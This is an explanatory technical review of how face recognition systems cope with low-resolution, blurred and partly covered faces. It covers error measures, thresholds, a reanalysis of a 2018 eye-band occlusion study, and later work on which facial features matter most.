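# Face recognition on low-resolution and partly covered faces: what the tests show about model reliability

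## How face recognition works and how it is tested on damaged images

Face recognition software identifies a person from a picture of their face. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces to look for an unknown person among stored pictures. It is very accurate on clear frontal photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of such software, reported in 2019 that when the best algorithms searched among 12 million people, they failed to rank the right person first in only about one search in a thousand. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites that result along with NIST's caution that accuracy declines when pictures are taken without a dedicated photographic set-up and nobody checks them.

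In a still from a shop's security camera, the face may be twenty pixels wide, out of focus, and half hidden by sunglasses or a cap. How much this harms recognition depends on which stage of processing it affects. It also depends on what the operator wants to know, because the same scores can be good enough for one use but not for another.

### From picture to score

The software first uses a detector to draw a box around each face in the picture. The detector is most likely to miss small and covered faces. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a survey for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, collected results on WIDER FACE, a public set of about 32,000 photographs containing nearly 394,000 faces. On the hardest part of the set, the 2019 detector RetinaFace reached an average precision of 91.8 out of 100, a measure that reflects both the faces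 found and the false alarms. When the photographs were shrunk to 640 pixels across, its score fell to 64.2 on the hardest part, but only from 96.9 to 94.9 on the easiest. A detector from 2021 reached 86.6 on the hardest part at the smaller size, so this weakness has lessened but still exists.

If the detector finds no face, the system produces no score. Testers count such pictures in the *rejection rate*, the share of images a system does not process. This rate is worth checking when a system seems unusually robust, because leaving out the worst pictures improves the average over the rest.

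Inside the box, the software then locates *landmarks*, points such as the corners of the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It uses them for *alignment*, which Merkle and colleagues describe as follows. The software computes one combination of shifting, turning and scaling that brings the eyes, nose and mouth as close as possible to fixed target positions, applies it to the picture, and crops the result to a standard size. A recognition network works considerably better when the eyes are always in the same place.

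Alignment applies one transformation to the whole picture, so an error at a single landmark displaces every pixel. *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* (2024) compares hand-marked landmarks with RetinaFace's and gives examples in which one or two misplaced points markedly change the size and position of the aligned face. On poor pictures there may be no correct landmark position to compare with. *FacePoseNet* (2017) notes that even human annotators' landmarks are ill-defined when the image is small or something covers the point. Dark glasses can therefore hurt recognition both by hiding the eyes and by throwing off the alignment. An experimenter who aligns the clear picture before painting over the eyes measures only the loss of the hidden detail.

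A neural network then turns the aligned face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Engineers train the network on a very large number of labelled photographs, adjusting it until images of the same person produce lists that are close together and images of different people produce lists that are far apart. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, used three openly available models of this type, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace, which are named after their training methods. Each model takes a face image of 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers. AdaFace was designed with low-quality images in mind.

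Because the network's input size is fixed, the software enlarges a face captured at 14 by 14 pixels to 112 by 112. This adds pixels but doesn't recover the lost detail, so researchers describe a face's resolution by its *eye distance*, the number of pixels between the centres of the pupils in the picture as captured. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) measured eye distance in MORPH, a widely used collection of mugshots, and found that the middle half of the images had values of 92 to 110 pixels. The paper also cites forensic guidance that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels. Faces in surveillance images often have far smaller eye distances.

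The last computation compares two embeddings. The usual *similarity score* is the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. Some vendors rescale it; NIST has met ranges as different as 0 to 1 and 300 to 10,000. To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a *threshold*, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that a score is not a probability: 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance that two pictures show the same person. A threshold that suits one algorithm may suit neither a competitor's nor the next version of the same product.

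### Verification, identification and classification

In *verification*, or one-to-one comparison, the system decides whether two pictures show the same person, as a passport gate does. It compares a single score with a single threshold.

In *identification*, or one-to-many search, the system scores a picture of an unknown person, the *probe*, against every picture in a *gallery* of stored pictures of known people. An automatic system such as a door lock or a boarding gate returns only candidates that score above a threshold, because no person checks them. A police investigator usually gets a ranked list of the most similar faces, however low their scores, and an examiner looks through it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses a threshold of zero to denote investigation and a threshold above zero to denote identification proper.

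A ranked search always returns a top match. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* because most academic experiments are *closed-set*, meaning the experimenters make sure that the person in the probe has a picture in the gallery. Real searches are *open-set*, meaning the person may have no picture there, in which case the top match is the wrong person.

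Some experiments use a simpler task, classification among a fixed set of known people. The network has one output for each person, say a hundred actors, and the tester records how often the highest output belongs to the right one. The test includes no strangers and uses no threshold, and adding a person usually means training the network again. An accuracy of 95% on this task is weak evidence of how accurate a search among millions would be, since the network could confuse each person with only 99 others.

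Software that estimates sex, age or mood from a face performs a different task from face recognition, and NIST tests it in a separate programme. In *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, Yang (2025) explains that recognition concerns who is in an image, while analysis concerns what can be said about the image. A system can classify everyone's sex correctly and still be unable to tell any two men apart. People often confuse the two tasks in public debate. Merino and colleagues point out that two of the studies behind press criticism of face recognition as racist and sexist had examined gender classification.

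### Measuring the errors

Testers call a comparison between images of the same person *mated* and a comparison between images of different people *non-mated*. The measures differ in which of these comparisons they count and whether they use a threshold.

| Measure | Out of | Share in which |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate (also false match rate) | non-mated comparisons | the score reaches the threshold |
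| False non-match rate | mated comparisons | the score stays below the threshold |
| True accept rate | mated comparisons | the score reaches the threshold (one minus the false non-match rate) |
| False positive identification rate | searches for people not in the gallery | anyone at all reaches the threshold |
| False negative identification rate | searches for people in the gallery | the right person does not appear at or above the threshold |
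| Rank-one misidentification rate | searches for people in the gallery | another person scores higher than the right one |

A true accept rate is only meaningful alongside its false accept rate, because a system with a threshold low enough to accept everyone has a true accept rate of 100%. Researchers therefore report the two together, for example a true accept rate of 95% at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

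Searching is harder than verifying, in large part because each added comparison is another chance of a false match. If each comparison with a stranger has the same independent chance f of reaching the threshold, a search of N strangers produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million and N at one million, that is about 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, but the risk still rises with N. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews evidence that the highest score for a wrong person rises as a gallery grows, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a lookalike, while the right person's score stays largely the same. In galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, first-place accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the gallery's size.

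Lowering the match threshold makes a face recognition system accept more correct matches and more false ones. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse this trade-off becomes on poor images. The researchers used AdaFace models to search a gallery of 12,926 men, with two mugshots of each. They set the threshold at 0.495, where false acceptances and false rejections were equally frequent for clear probe images. At that threshold, the models accepted 99.8% of searches for men in the gallery and 0.2% of searches for men who were not. When the researchers reduced the probe faces to 14 by 14 pixels, with about 5 pixels between the eyes, the same threshold accepted only 0.9% of searches for men in the gallery. The models now rejected nearly every search, whether or not the man was in the gallery.

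Lowering the threshold to 0.322, the best value for these tiny faces, raised acceptance of the men in the gallery to 64.4%, but it also raised the false positive identification rate from about zero to 34.9%. Even when the system accepted a search for a man who was in the gallery, its top candidate was someone else in 16 to 34% of cases, depending on the gallery. An operator also cannot choose the best threshold in advance without knowing how bad the next picture will be.

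### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A woman's picture is in the gallery, the threshold is 0.45, and the system receives three versions of the same probe: clear, with dark glasses, and with dark glasses and blur.

| Probe | Right person's score | Best wrong score | Verification against her own picture | Ranked search, no threshold | Search with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
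| Clear | 0.72 | 0.31 | match | right person first | right person |
| Dark glasses | 0.52 | 0.31 | match | right person first | right person |
| Dark glasses and blur | 0.33 | 0.35 | no match | wrong person first | nobody |

The glasses caused no wrong decisions, but they reduced the margin over the threshold from 0.27 to 0.07 and the lead over the highest-scoring wrong person from 0.41 to 0.21. That left little margin when the blur was added. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in real searches, where almost everyone kept first place with sunglasses alone, but noticeably more people lost it when the images were also blurred.

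In the last row, the verification system makes a false non-match, so she has to try again or show her papers. The search with a threshold fails to find her but doesn't return anyone else. The ranked search puts a stranger at the top of the list, and the low score of 0.35 is the only sign of an error. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would let her through verification again, but the search would then declare the stranger a match. Because the stranger scores higher than she does, no threshold can accept her and reject the stranger.

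One task can fail while another succeeds. If her score had fallen only to 0.40 and the best wrong score had stayed at 0.31, verification would have failed, but the ranked search would still have ranked her first. If the gallery had held no picture of her, the ranked search would have put a stranger first, with a score of 0.31, even when given the clear photograph.

Researchers use conflicting terms for the error in that last row. Tian and colleagues count a search as a false positive identification when a wrong person outscores the right one, and they call the share of such searches the "false positive identification rate". Bhatta and colleagues did the same in 2023, and Merino and colleagues use the term for an examiner who picks the wrong candidate. NIST's rate covers only searches for people who are *not* in the gallery, so NIST would count the blurred search as a miss, or false negative,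 and leave it out of the false positive rate. The name *rank-one misidentification* avoids the confusion. An operator can lower NIST's rate by raising the threshold, but a rank-one misidentification doesn't depend on a threshold, only on the pictures, the model and the people in the gallery.

### Building a robustness test

To learn how a system copes with poor pictures, testers damage good photographs on purpose instead of collecting poor ones, because the faults in real poor pictures occur together. A surveillance still is usually small, blurred, badly lit and taken from above, so when recognition fails, nobody can tell which fault caused the failure. Testers keep the people, the pairs of images and the gallery fixed, change one property of the probe in steps, and compare each step with the clean result, so that any fall in accuracy can only come from that change.

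Pangelinan and colleagues combined nine galleries with four versions of every probe: the original, a moderate blur, a reduction to 18 by 18 pixels, and a reduction to 14 by 14. Comparing the blur with the 18-pixel version shows the effect of the type of damage, and comparing the 18-pixel and 14-pixel versions shows the effect of its severity. Changing only the level of damage shifted results by tens of percentage points, while changing only the gallery shifted them by a few.

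Blur should be measured relative to the size of the face, because a blur that spreads each point over four pixels is mild on a large face but severe on a small one. Yang therefore divides the width of the blur by the distance between the eyes. In her preliminary results, the similarity scores for pictures of the same person (mated scores) fall as that ratio rises from below 0.01 to 0.04. For the gallery, Tian and colleagues required pictures from a different session than the probe, because two photographs from one sitting share lighting, hair and clothing, and a model can match those instead of the face.

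Accuracy alone may be too blunt a measure for such a test. With good photographs and a gallery of a few thousand people, a modern model may make no errors at all, before or after mild damage. Bhatta and colleagues, in the 2023 study, therefore looked at how far apart the mated and non-mated scores lie. A common measure of this is *d-prime*:

d′ = |mean of mated scores − mean of non-mated scores| / √((variance of mated + variance of non-mated) / 2)

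A larger d′ means less overlap and so fewer expected errors, provided that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For each probe, the researchers also recorded the right person's score minus the highest score for any wrong person. This difference is the lead, which was 0.41, 0.21 and −0.02 in the invented example, and every negative value is a rank-one misidentification.

A controlled test is useful because it isolates one cause of error, but Pangelinan and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits what it can show. Real probe images combine pose, expression, covering and bad light, and testing one of these alone reveals little about their combined effect. Artificial damage may also differ from real damage, which is a particular problem for tests of low resolution.

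These tests do not cover deliberate attacks on the model. Blur, noise and lost pixels are *corruptions*, changes that occur without intent to deceive. An *adversarial* change is one that somebody computes to fool a model, typically by working out how each pixel affects the score and then altering the picture in the direction that does the most damage. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. A corruption test measures what usually happens under a given kind of damage, while in an adversarial test the tester looks for the worst result an opponent can cause. Good results on one are no evidence about the other. A robber who wears sunglasses falls between the two cases, since he means to hide but has computed nothing. Testers treat the sunglasses as *occlusion*, the covering of part of the face.

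*A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2021) sorts occlusion tests into five kinds, from most to least realistic: photographs of people wearing actual sunglasses or scarves; pictures that show only part of a face; everyday photographs with objects added by software; faces covered by plain black or white rectangles; and faces covered by unrelated images, such as a baboon. According to the survey, covering faces makes two pictures of the same person less alike and pictures of different people more alike, because the different people now share the same covering. A black rectangle looks nothing like a pair of glasses, but the tester knows exactly which pixels it covers and can use the position of the eyes to place it by the same rule on thousands of faces.

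## A black band across the eyes

In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) put a black band across the eyes in nearly 2,800 photographs and measured how often five face recognition systems could still tell that two pictures showed the same person. They suspected that crude image editing, done without any knowledge of the network, would do as much harm as an attack computed to fool it. All five systems date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The test is still worth examining in detail because the band probably both hid the eyes and raised the threshold that every pair of pictures had to reach.

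### The band and the other four changes

Software first located the eyes in each clean picture. Let y_e be the average height of the two eye centres and d the horizontal distance between them. The band consists of every pixel whose row y satisfies

y_e − d/ψ ≤ y ≤ y_e + d/ψ

and all of these pixels turn black, across the full width of the picture. The parameter ψ (the Greek letter psi) sets the thickness. The band is 2d/ψ pixels high, so a larger ψ makes it thinner. With an eye distance of 60 pixels and ψ set to 4, to take round numbers, it reaches 15 pixels above the eye line and 15 below, 30 in all. On a face half that size it would be 15 pixels high and hide the same part of the face. Unlike a pair of dark glasses, it also runs across the temples, the hair and the background.

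Two of the other changes also use the position of the landmarks, but cover different parts of the face. One blacks out the forehead and eyebrows, and the other blacks out the area where a beard would grow. The remaining two don't depend on where the face is. For the grid, the researchers picked points along the top and left edges of the picture and joined each to a point on the opposite edge with a black line one pixel wide. For the noise, they picked pixels at random and flipped one of the three most significant bits of the brightness value. On a scale from 0 to 255, this changes a pixel's brightness by 128, 64 or 32, which leaves bright specks on dark skin and dark specks on bright skin.

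Goswami and colleagues call all five changes adversarial attacks, although nobody computed them against a particular network.

### Accuracy with and without the band

Four of the five systems were neural networks. OpenFace is an open version of an earlier model, FaceNet. VGG-Face is a large convolutional network, and LightCNN is a much smaller one. L-CSSE builds on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version. The fifth system, a commercial matcher, did not use deep learning. The researchers did not retrain any of them for the test.

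The images came from two public collections, MEDS-II and PaSC (the Point and Shoot Challenge). The researchers compared each of 858 frontal MEDS-II images, showing 518 people, with every other. They split 4,688 frontal PaSC images of 293 people into two halves and compared every image in one half with every image in the other. The table gives the true accept rate in percent at a false accept rate of 1%.

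| System | Collection | Unaltered | Eye band | Forehead and brows | Beard area | Grid | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | MEDS | 24.1 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| OpenFace | MEDS | 66.7 | 16.4 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| VGG-Face | MEDS | 78.4 | 10.9 | 25.7 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 45.0 |
| LightCNN | MEDS | 89.3 | 26.7 | 62.8 | 70.7 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| L-CSSE | MEDS | 89.1 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 70.5 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
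| Commercial | PaSC | 40.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| OpenFace | PaSC | 39.4 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| VGG-Face | PaSC | 54.3 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| LightCNN | PaSC | 60.1 | 24.4 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| L-CSSE | PaSC | 61.2 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 36.9 |

On MEDS, the eye band reduced every system's performance the most, by a wide margin. The pattern is less clear on PaSC, where the noise and the grid reduced VGG-Face's performance more than the band did, and covering the forehead reduced L-CSSE's performance more than covering the eyes.

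These figures come from the paper's table because some of the drops given in its text are different. For VGG-Face on PaSC, the text gives a loss of 28.1 points with the grid, but the table gives 51.1. The 28.1-point loss is the one on MEDS. For the noise, the text gives a loss of about 29 points and the table gives 53.

The paper concludes that deep networks lose more accuracy than the older commercial matcher, but this depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting rate. On MEDS the matcher started at 24.1%, so it could not lose more than 24.1 points. As a share of its starting rate, it lost 13% with the grid, against 10% for LightCNN and 8% for L-CSSE, and it lost everything with the eye band. The grid results on PaSC support the conclusion better, because three of the four networks lost a larger share there than the matcher did.

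### What the unaltered half of the pictures implies

The researchers put the band on a random half of the images. If each picture has an even chance of a band, about a quarter of the pairs have no band, half have it on one picture, and a quarter have it on both. The published rates average over all three groups, so readers can learn little about any one group directly from them.

This estimate is inferred from the published figures. If the threshold stayed the same, the quarter of mated pairs without a band should have matched as often as before, and the other three quarters must account for the rest of the published rate. For LightCNN on MEDS, the band-free pairs would contribute 0.25 × 89.3 = 22.3 points. That leaves 4.4 points for the other three quarters, a true accept rate of 5.8% among those pairs.

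| System (MEDS) | Unaltered | A quarter of that | Published rate with band | Implied rate for pairs with a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 89.3 | 22.3 | 26.7 | 5.8 |
| L-CSSE | 89.1 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 6.7 |
| OpenFace | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.4 | just below 0 |
| VGG-Face | 78.4 | 19.6 | 10.9 | below 0 |
| Commercial | 24.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 | below 0 |

If the threshold was fixed, LightCNN and L-CSSE would have failed on nearly every mated pair with a band on either picture, so the fall in their overall accept rate, to about 27%, would understate the harm. For OpenFace and VGG-Face, the same calculation gives a negative accept rate for banded pairs, which is impossible. The gap for OpenFace is small enough to be chance, but the gap for VGG-Face is too large. To produce its 10.9% with a fixed threshold, only 14% of the mated pairs could have been free of bands, instead of 25%. The threshold therefore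 can't have been fixed for VGG-Face, or for the commercial matcher, which rejected even pairs of untouched pictures that it had accepted before.

The likely reason is that the threshold rose. Goswami and colleagues computed new scores for each kind of change and reported results at a 1% false accept rate, so they had to set the threshold where only 1% of the new non-mated scores exceeded it. In a quarter of those non-mated pairs, both faces had the same band, and Zeng and colleagues noted that a shared covering makes strangers look more alike.

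A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the scores of stranger pairs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Then 1% of them exceed 0.33, which is the threshold. If both photos have a band in a quarter of the pairs, and that quarter averages 0.40 with the same spread, nearly all the top scores come from it. The top 1% of all stranger pairs is then roughly the top 4% of that quarter, so the threshold rises to about 0.58. Two clear photos of the same woman that score 0.50 would match at the first threshold but not at the second, even though neither has a band.

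The VGG-Face results give a minimum size for the shift. Even if every pair with a band failed, the band-free quarter of pairs supplied only 10.9 percentage points, so at most 44% of those pairs still matched, down from 78%.

The zeros for the commercial matcher may have another cause. Goswami and colleagues ran a standard face detector, Viola-Jones, on the distorted pictures, and it found a face in only about 60% of them. If the matcher also missed many faces, its results depend on the score it gave those pictures. A fixed default score could affect the threshold in the same way as two matching bands.

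In ordinary use, the match threshold is fixed and usually only the probe has covered eyes, so pairs of uncovered faces are unaffected. If the stored pictures also include faces with bars or dark glasses, the resemblance between strangers with covered eyes causes false matches.

A later competition, *OCFR 2022* (2022), used computer-drawn coverings and had a round in which both pictures were covered. In its hardest version, every entry rejected more than 90% of mated pairs at a false match rate of 1%, which is consistent with the very low acceptance rates inferred here for mated pairs with bands. One entry aligned only 22.2% of the faces, so some failures happened before any network computed an embedding.

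### Why a plain patch disturbs an embedding

A black rectangle contains no information about anyone, but a convolutional network has no built-in way to skip it and use the rest of the face. The network's first layer applies small filters, many of which respond to edges, across the whole picture, and each later layer combines the responses of the one before. The band removes the responses that the eyes would have produced and adds two long, high-contrast edges that no ordinary face has. Goswami and colleagues inspected the filter responses to altered pictures and found that many of these responses mainly encoded the distortion.

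The band also covers a part of the face that can matter a lot for recognition. *On Improving the Generalization of Face Recognition in the Presence of Occlusions* (2020) reports that its own network's representation of the whole face responded most strongly around the eyes. To compensate, it trained a second attention map to draw on whatever part of the face was uncovered.

A simplified calculation shows how one patch can make a person less like herself and more like strangers. Let u be the direction of her embedding from a clear picture, and suppose the band weakens this part to 0.6 and adds 0.6 of a new direction p, at right angles to u and the same for everybody. The similarity between her banded and her clear picture is then

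0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.71

where it would have been 1 without the band. Take a stranger whose clear embedding is at right angles to hers, so that their clear pictures score 0. With a band on both, the shared part alone gives 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.50. With a band on only one of the two pictures, the score stays at 0. Real networks don't add directions together this neatly, but the calculation reproduces both the fall in mated scores and the rise in the threshold.

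It also suggests that removing the patch might undo much of the damage, even without recovering the real eyes. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *How much of a face is a face* because they were concerned about the black bars that doctors put over patients' eyes in published photographs. They erased the eyes from computer-generated portraits, used an image generator to fill in plausible new ones, and compared the results with the originals using an open recognition model from the Dlib library. The model matched 98.87% of the 8,702 altered portraits to their originals. When the generator replaced the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth together, the rate fell to 33.93%.

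The generator had no information about the missing eyes, so the match must have depended on the rest of the face. This is consistent with the idea that the black patch itself causes much of the recognition failure. However, the test was very easy because both sides of each comparison came from the same image, with identical lighting, pose and skin, while Goswami and colleagues compared different photographs. Cho and colleagues also used the library's default threshold and measured matches with the original only, so their figures do not show how often the repaired face would have matched somebody else. Even so, a bar over the eyes gives patients weak protection against somebody who can compare the covered image with the original photograph online.

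### The comparison with computed attacks

Goswami and colleagues ran two computed attacks against VGG-Face to see whether the simple changes were as harmful. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign a picture to another class. A universal perturbation is a single faint noise pattern that causes errors on most pictures. On PaSC, the simple changes reduced accuracy about as much as the computed attacks did, and the researchers concluded that deep models cannot withstand even simple disturbances.

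On MEDS, the eye band lowered VGG-Face from 78.4% to 10.9%, while the paper reports that the computed attacks had minimal effect. The two changes are also hard to compare, because the band visibly removes a large and informative part of the face, while the computed patterns are almost invisible and leave all the detail in place. When both cause a similar drop in accuracy, an operator has to worry about both, but the similarity doesn't show that the network has the same weakness in the two cases.

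### Detecting and repairing altered pictures

If a distortion changes what happens inside the network, the inside of the network may be a good place to look for it. The researchers fed 40,000 ordinary frontal faces from a third collection, CMU Multi-PIE, through the network and recorded the average response μ at every layer. For a new picture they measured how far each layer's response φ lay from that average, using the Canberra distance:

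distance = Σ |φ_z − μ_z| / (|φ_z| + |μ_z|)

with the sum running over all the numbers z that the layer produces. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and what counts is the relative difference: 0.2 against an average of 0.1 adds as much as 20 against 10. A faint response that doubles is therefore as noticeable as a strong one that doubles. VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each picture yields 20 distances. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, then learned to tell altered from unaltered pictures using 10,000 examples of each.

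Half the pictures in each test set were altered, so guessing would score 50%. With VGG-Face, the detector classified 99.7% of pictures correctly for the eye band on PaSC and 86.0% on MEDS. With LightCNN, it scored 90.6% and 91.9%. Two earlier detection methods scored between 80% and 85% on the same pictures. Using a single well-chosen layer worked almost as well, averaging 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS over all five changes. The detector's most common mistake was classifying very bright or very dark photographs as altered, and the researchers attribute the weaker result on MEDS to this.

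The detector was trained on the same five changes used in the test, including 2,000 pictures with black bands. The results show that it recognises a black band after this training, but not that it would notice a type of covering that was not in the training examples.

Rejecting a distorted picture avoids a wrong answer but leaves the operator with none, so the researchers also tried to reduce the effect of the distortion. They compared each filter's response to a clean picture and to its distorted version, then switched off the filters that changed most in the most affected layers. They also smoothed the picture by replacing each pixel with the median of the 5 by 5 square around it. For VGG-Face on MEDS, this raised the true accept rate on distorted pictures from 30.5% to 40.6%, compared with 78.4% on clean pictures. For LightCNN, the rate on distorted pictures rose from 41.6% to 61.3%.

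These results combine the changes, and the smoothing probably helped more with the grid and the noise than with the band. A line one pixel wide fills only about 5 of the 25 pixels in the square, so it has little effect on the median. In the middle of a thick black band, all 25 pixels are black, so the median is black too.

### Are the eyes special, or just part of a large covering?

A test of another network four years earlier had produced a much more favourable result. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, trained DeepID2+ on about 290,000 ordinary photographs. They then covered between 10% and 70% of each test face in LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a standard collection of press and web photographs. With 40% of the face covered, the network still judged more than 90% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell quickly only beyond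 50%, when the covering reached the eyes. A combination of 25 such networks still scored 88.2% when only the forehead and hair were visible.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Goswami and colleagues comes from the measure used. Half the pairs in LFW are mated, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a false match counts the same as a missed one. If mated and non-mated scores follow bell curves of equal width, 90% accuracy corresponds to a true accept rate of only about 59% at a 1% false accept rate, while the single network's 98.7% accuracy on uncovered faces corresponds to about 98%. The nine-point loss in accuracy is then a loss of nearly forty points in true accept rate.

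The DeepID2+ tests also can't show whether the eyes are special. The covering grew until only the forehead and hair were left, so the eyes disappeared as the covered area passed half the face, and either could explain the steep fall in accuracy. The evidence is stronger that features from the deeper layers stayed far more accurate than those from the first convolutional layer. The first-layer features lost accuracy early, much like the hand-designed texture features that preceded deep learning, which had dropped below 70% with 40% of the face covered. Sun and colleagues suggest that deep layers capture the face as a whole and depend less on any one spot, and they saw the same pattern with blocks at random positions.

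In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition*, Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel (2016) compared two real coverings worn by the same people, which comes closer to separating the effect of covering the eyes from the effect of how much of the face is covered. They stored one plain photograph of each of 110 people from the AR database, then searched for each person using pictures with either sunglasses or a scarf over the lower face. VGG-Face put the right person first in 33.6% of searches with sunglasses and 86.4% with the scarf. With pictures from a second session two weeks later, the rates were 29.1% and 85.5%. A scarf usually hides more of the face than sunglasses do, so the amount of face covered cannot explain this gap.

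Bad alignment is not an obvious explanation either, because recognition in the same study tolerated errors in locating facial features of up to 10% of the distance between the eyes. The second network tested, Lightened CNN, found the right person in only 5.5% of searches with sunglasses and 12.7% with the scarf. Both results are too poor to show much about the difference between the two coverings.

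Biswas and Blanco-Medina (2021), in *State of the Art*, studied covered eyes because people who distribute images of child sexual abuse often cover the victims' eyes, which makes the children harder for police to identify. They trained a support vector machine on the embeddings of uncovered faces and tested how well it identified the same people with their eyes blacked out. On CFPW, a set of 7,000 photographs of 500 celebrities, FaceNet was the most accurate network, at 54.1%. Dlib reached 50.9%, and ArcFace never exceeded 4%. A method that compared compact image fingerprints without a neural network was more accurate than all of them, at 63.2%.

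The 54% is hard to interpret. Biswas and Blanco-Medina give no score for the same classifier on uncovered faces, so the size of the drop is unknown. FaceNet's score ranged from 6.7% to 54.1% depending on which of five versions of the support vector machine used its embeddings, so quoting only the best one overstates its performance. The covered test pictures also seem to have been copies of the training pictures, which would favour a method that fingerprints the remaining pixels.

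ArcFace's collapse is the strangest result. Biswas and Blanco-Medina attribute it to ArcFace's training, which uses only uncovered faces. The training packs each person's embeddings tightly around a centre and pushes the centres apart, so a covered face may land far from its own centre. That is plausible, but without a score on clear faces, we can't tell whether the cause was instead a fault in how the pictures were prepared.

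### Covered eyes and newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure similarity scores or the importance of each part of the face, and their results differ on whether the eyes or the nose matter more. In *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026) covered the eyes, nose or mouth in celebrity portraits and compared each picture with its uncovered original. Covering the eyes lowered the similarity most, followed by the nose, while covering the mouth lowered it much less. They had enlarged the rectangle over the eyes to make sure it hid them but kept the other two tight, so the larger covered area may explain some of the eyes' greater effect.

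Other researchers found the nose most important. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) traced which pixels contributed most to a match in nine models, including several trained with the ArcFace method. The nose accounted for 19% to 30% of the critical area. Covering the most relevant 1% of the picture cut the similarity score by 0.115 on average, four times as much as covering random spots. A drop of that size changes the decision only for pairs already close to the threshold.

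In *VOIDFace* (2025), which tested a system that processes the face in separate patches, leaving out the nose caused a significant drop in performance, while leaving out either eye usually did not. This is weaker evidence against the importance of the eyes than it seems, because faces are roughly symmetrical and the remaining eye can largely substitute for the missing one, whereas a black band covers both.

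*NullFace* (2025) anonymised portraits except for chosen parts and tested whether AdaFace could still identify the person. AdaFace identified very few people from the eyes alone, and more from the nose alone than from the eyes and mouth together. It identified the most from the eyes and nose together. These results are compatible with a large loss in recognition from a band across the eyes, because covering a feature can do serious harm even when that feature is of little use by itself.

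Heavy covering of the face still causes errors in better models. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) describes a network for poor surveillance pictures. A router sends each patch of the face to specialised sub-networks, one of them mainly for landmarks such as the eyes and nose. The network outperformed earlier models on long-range surveillance video, but heavy covering by masks, caps or scarves was still one of its five main causes of failure. In the failed cases, the sub-networks often responded to the background or to large smooth areas with no useful detail.

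## Reducing the number of pixels on the face

A low-resolution picture still shows every part of the face but loses fine detail throughout, whereas a black band removes one part and leaves the rest sharp. To test how much of this loss a recognition model can tolerate, Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll (2021), in *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Training Strategies*, shrank ordinary photographs step by step, down to 5 by 5 pixels. Their model was a 50-layer network trained with the ArcFace method on about 5.8 million photographs of 87,000 people. On LFW, it judged 99.23% of pairs correctly when both pictures were clear and 54.65% when one of the two had only 5 by 5 pixels. Guessing would give 50%.

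### Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again

The network only takes pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, so the researchers shrank each face and then enlarged it again:

small version = U(D_r(I))

D_r reduces the picture I to r by r pixels, and U enlarges the result to 112 by 112. Both steps use bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels around it. With r = 14, each pixel in the reduced picture replaces a block of 8 by 8 old ones, so the reduced picture has 196 values per colour instead of 12,544.

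Averaging neighbouring pixels hardly changes a cheek, where they are nearly the same, but at the edge of an eyelid it mixes dark lashes and bright skin into grey. Knoche and colleagues compared pictures pixel by pixel before and after shrinking and found that the eyes, nose and mouth had changed heavily in all five collections they used. Shrinking therefore does the most damage to features that carry much of the information about who a person is.

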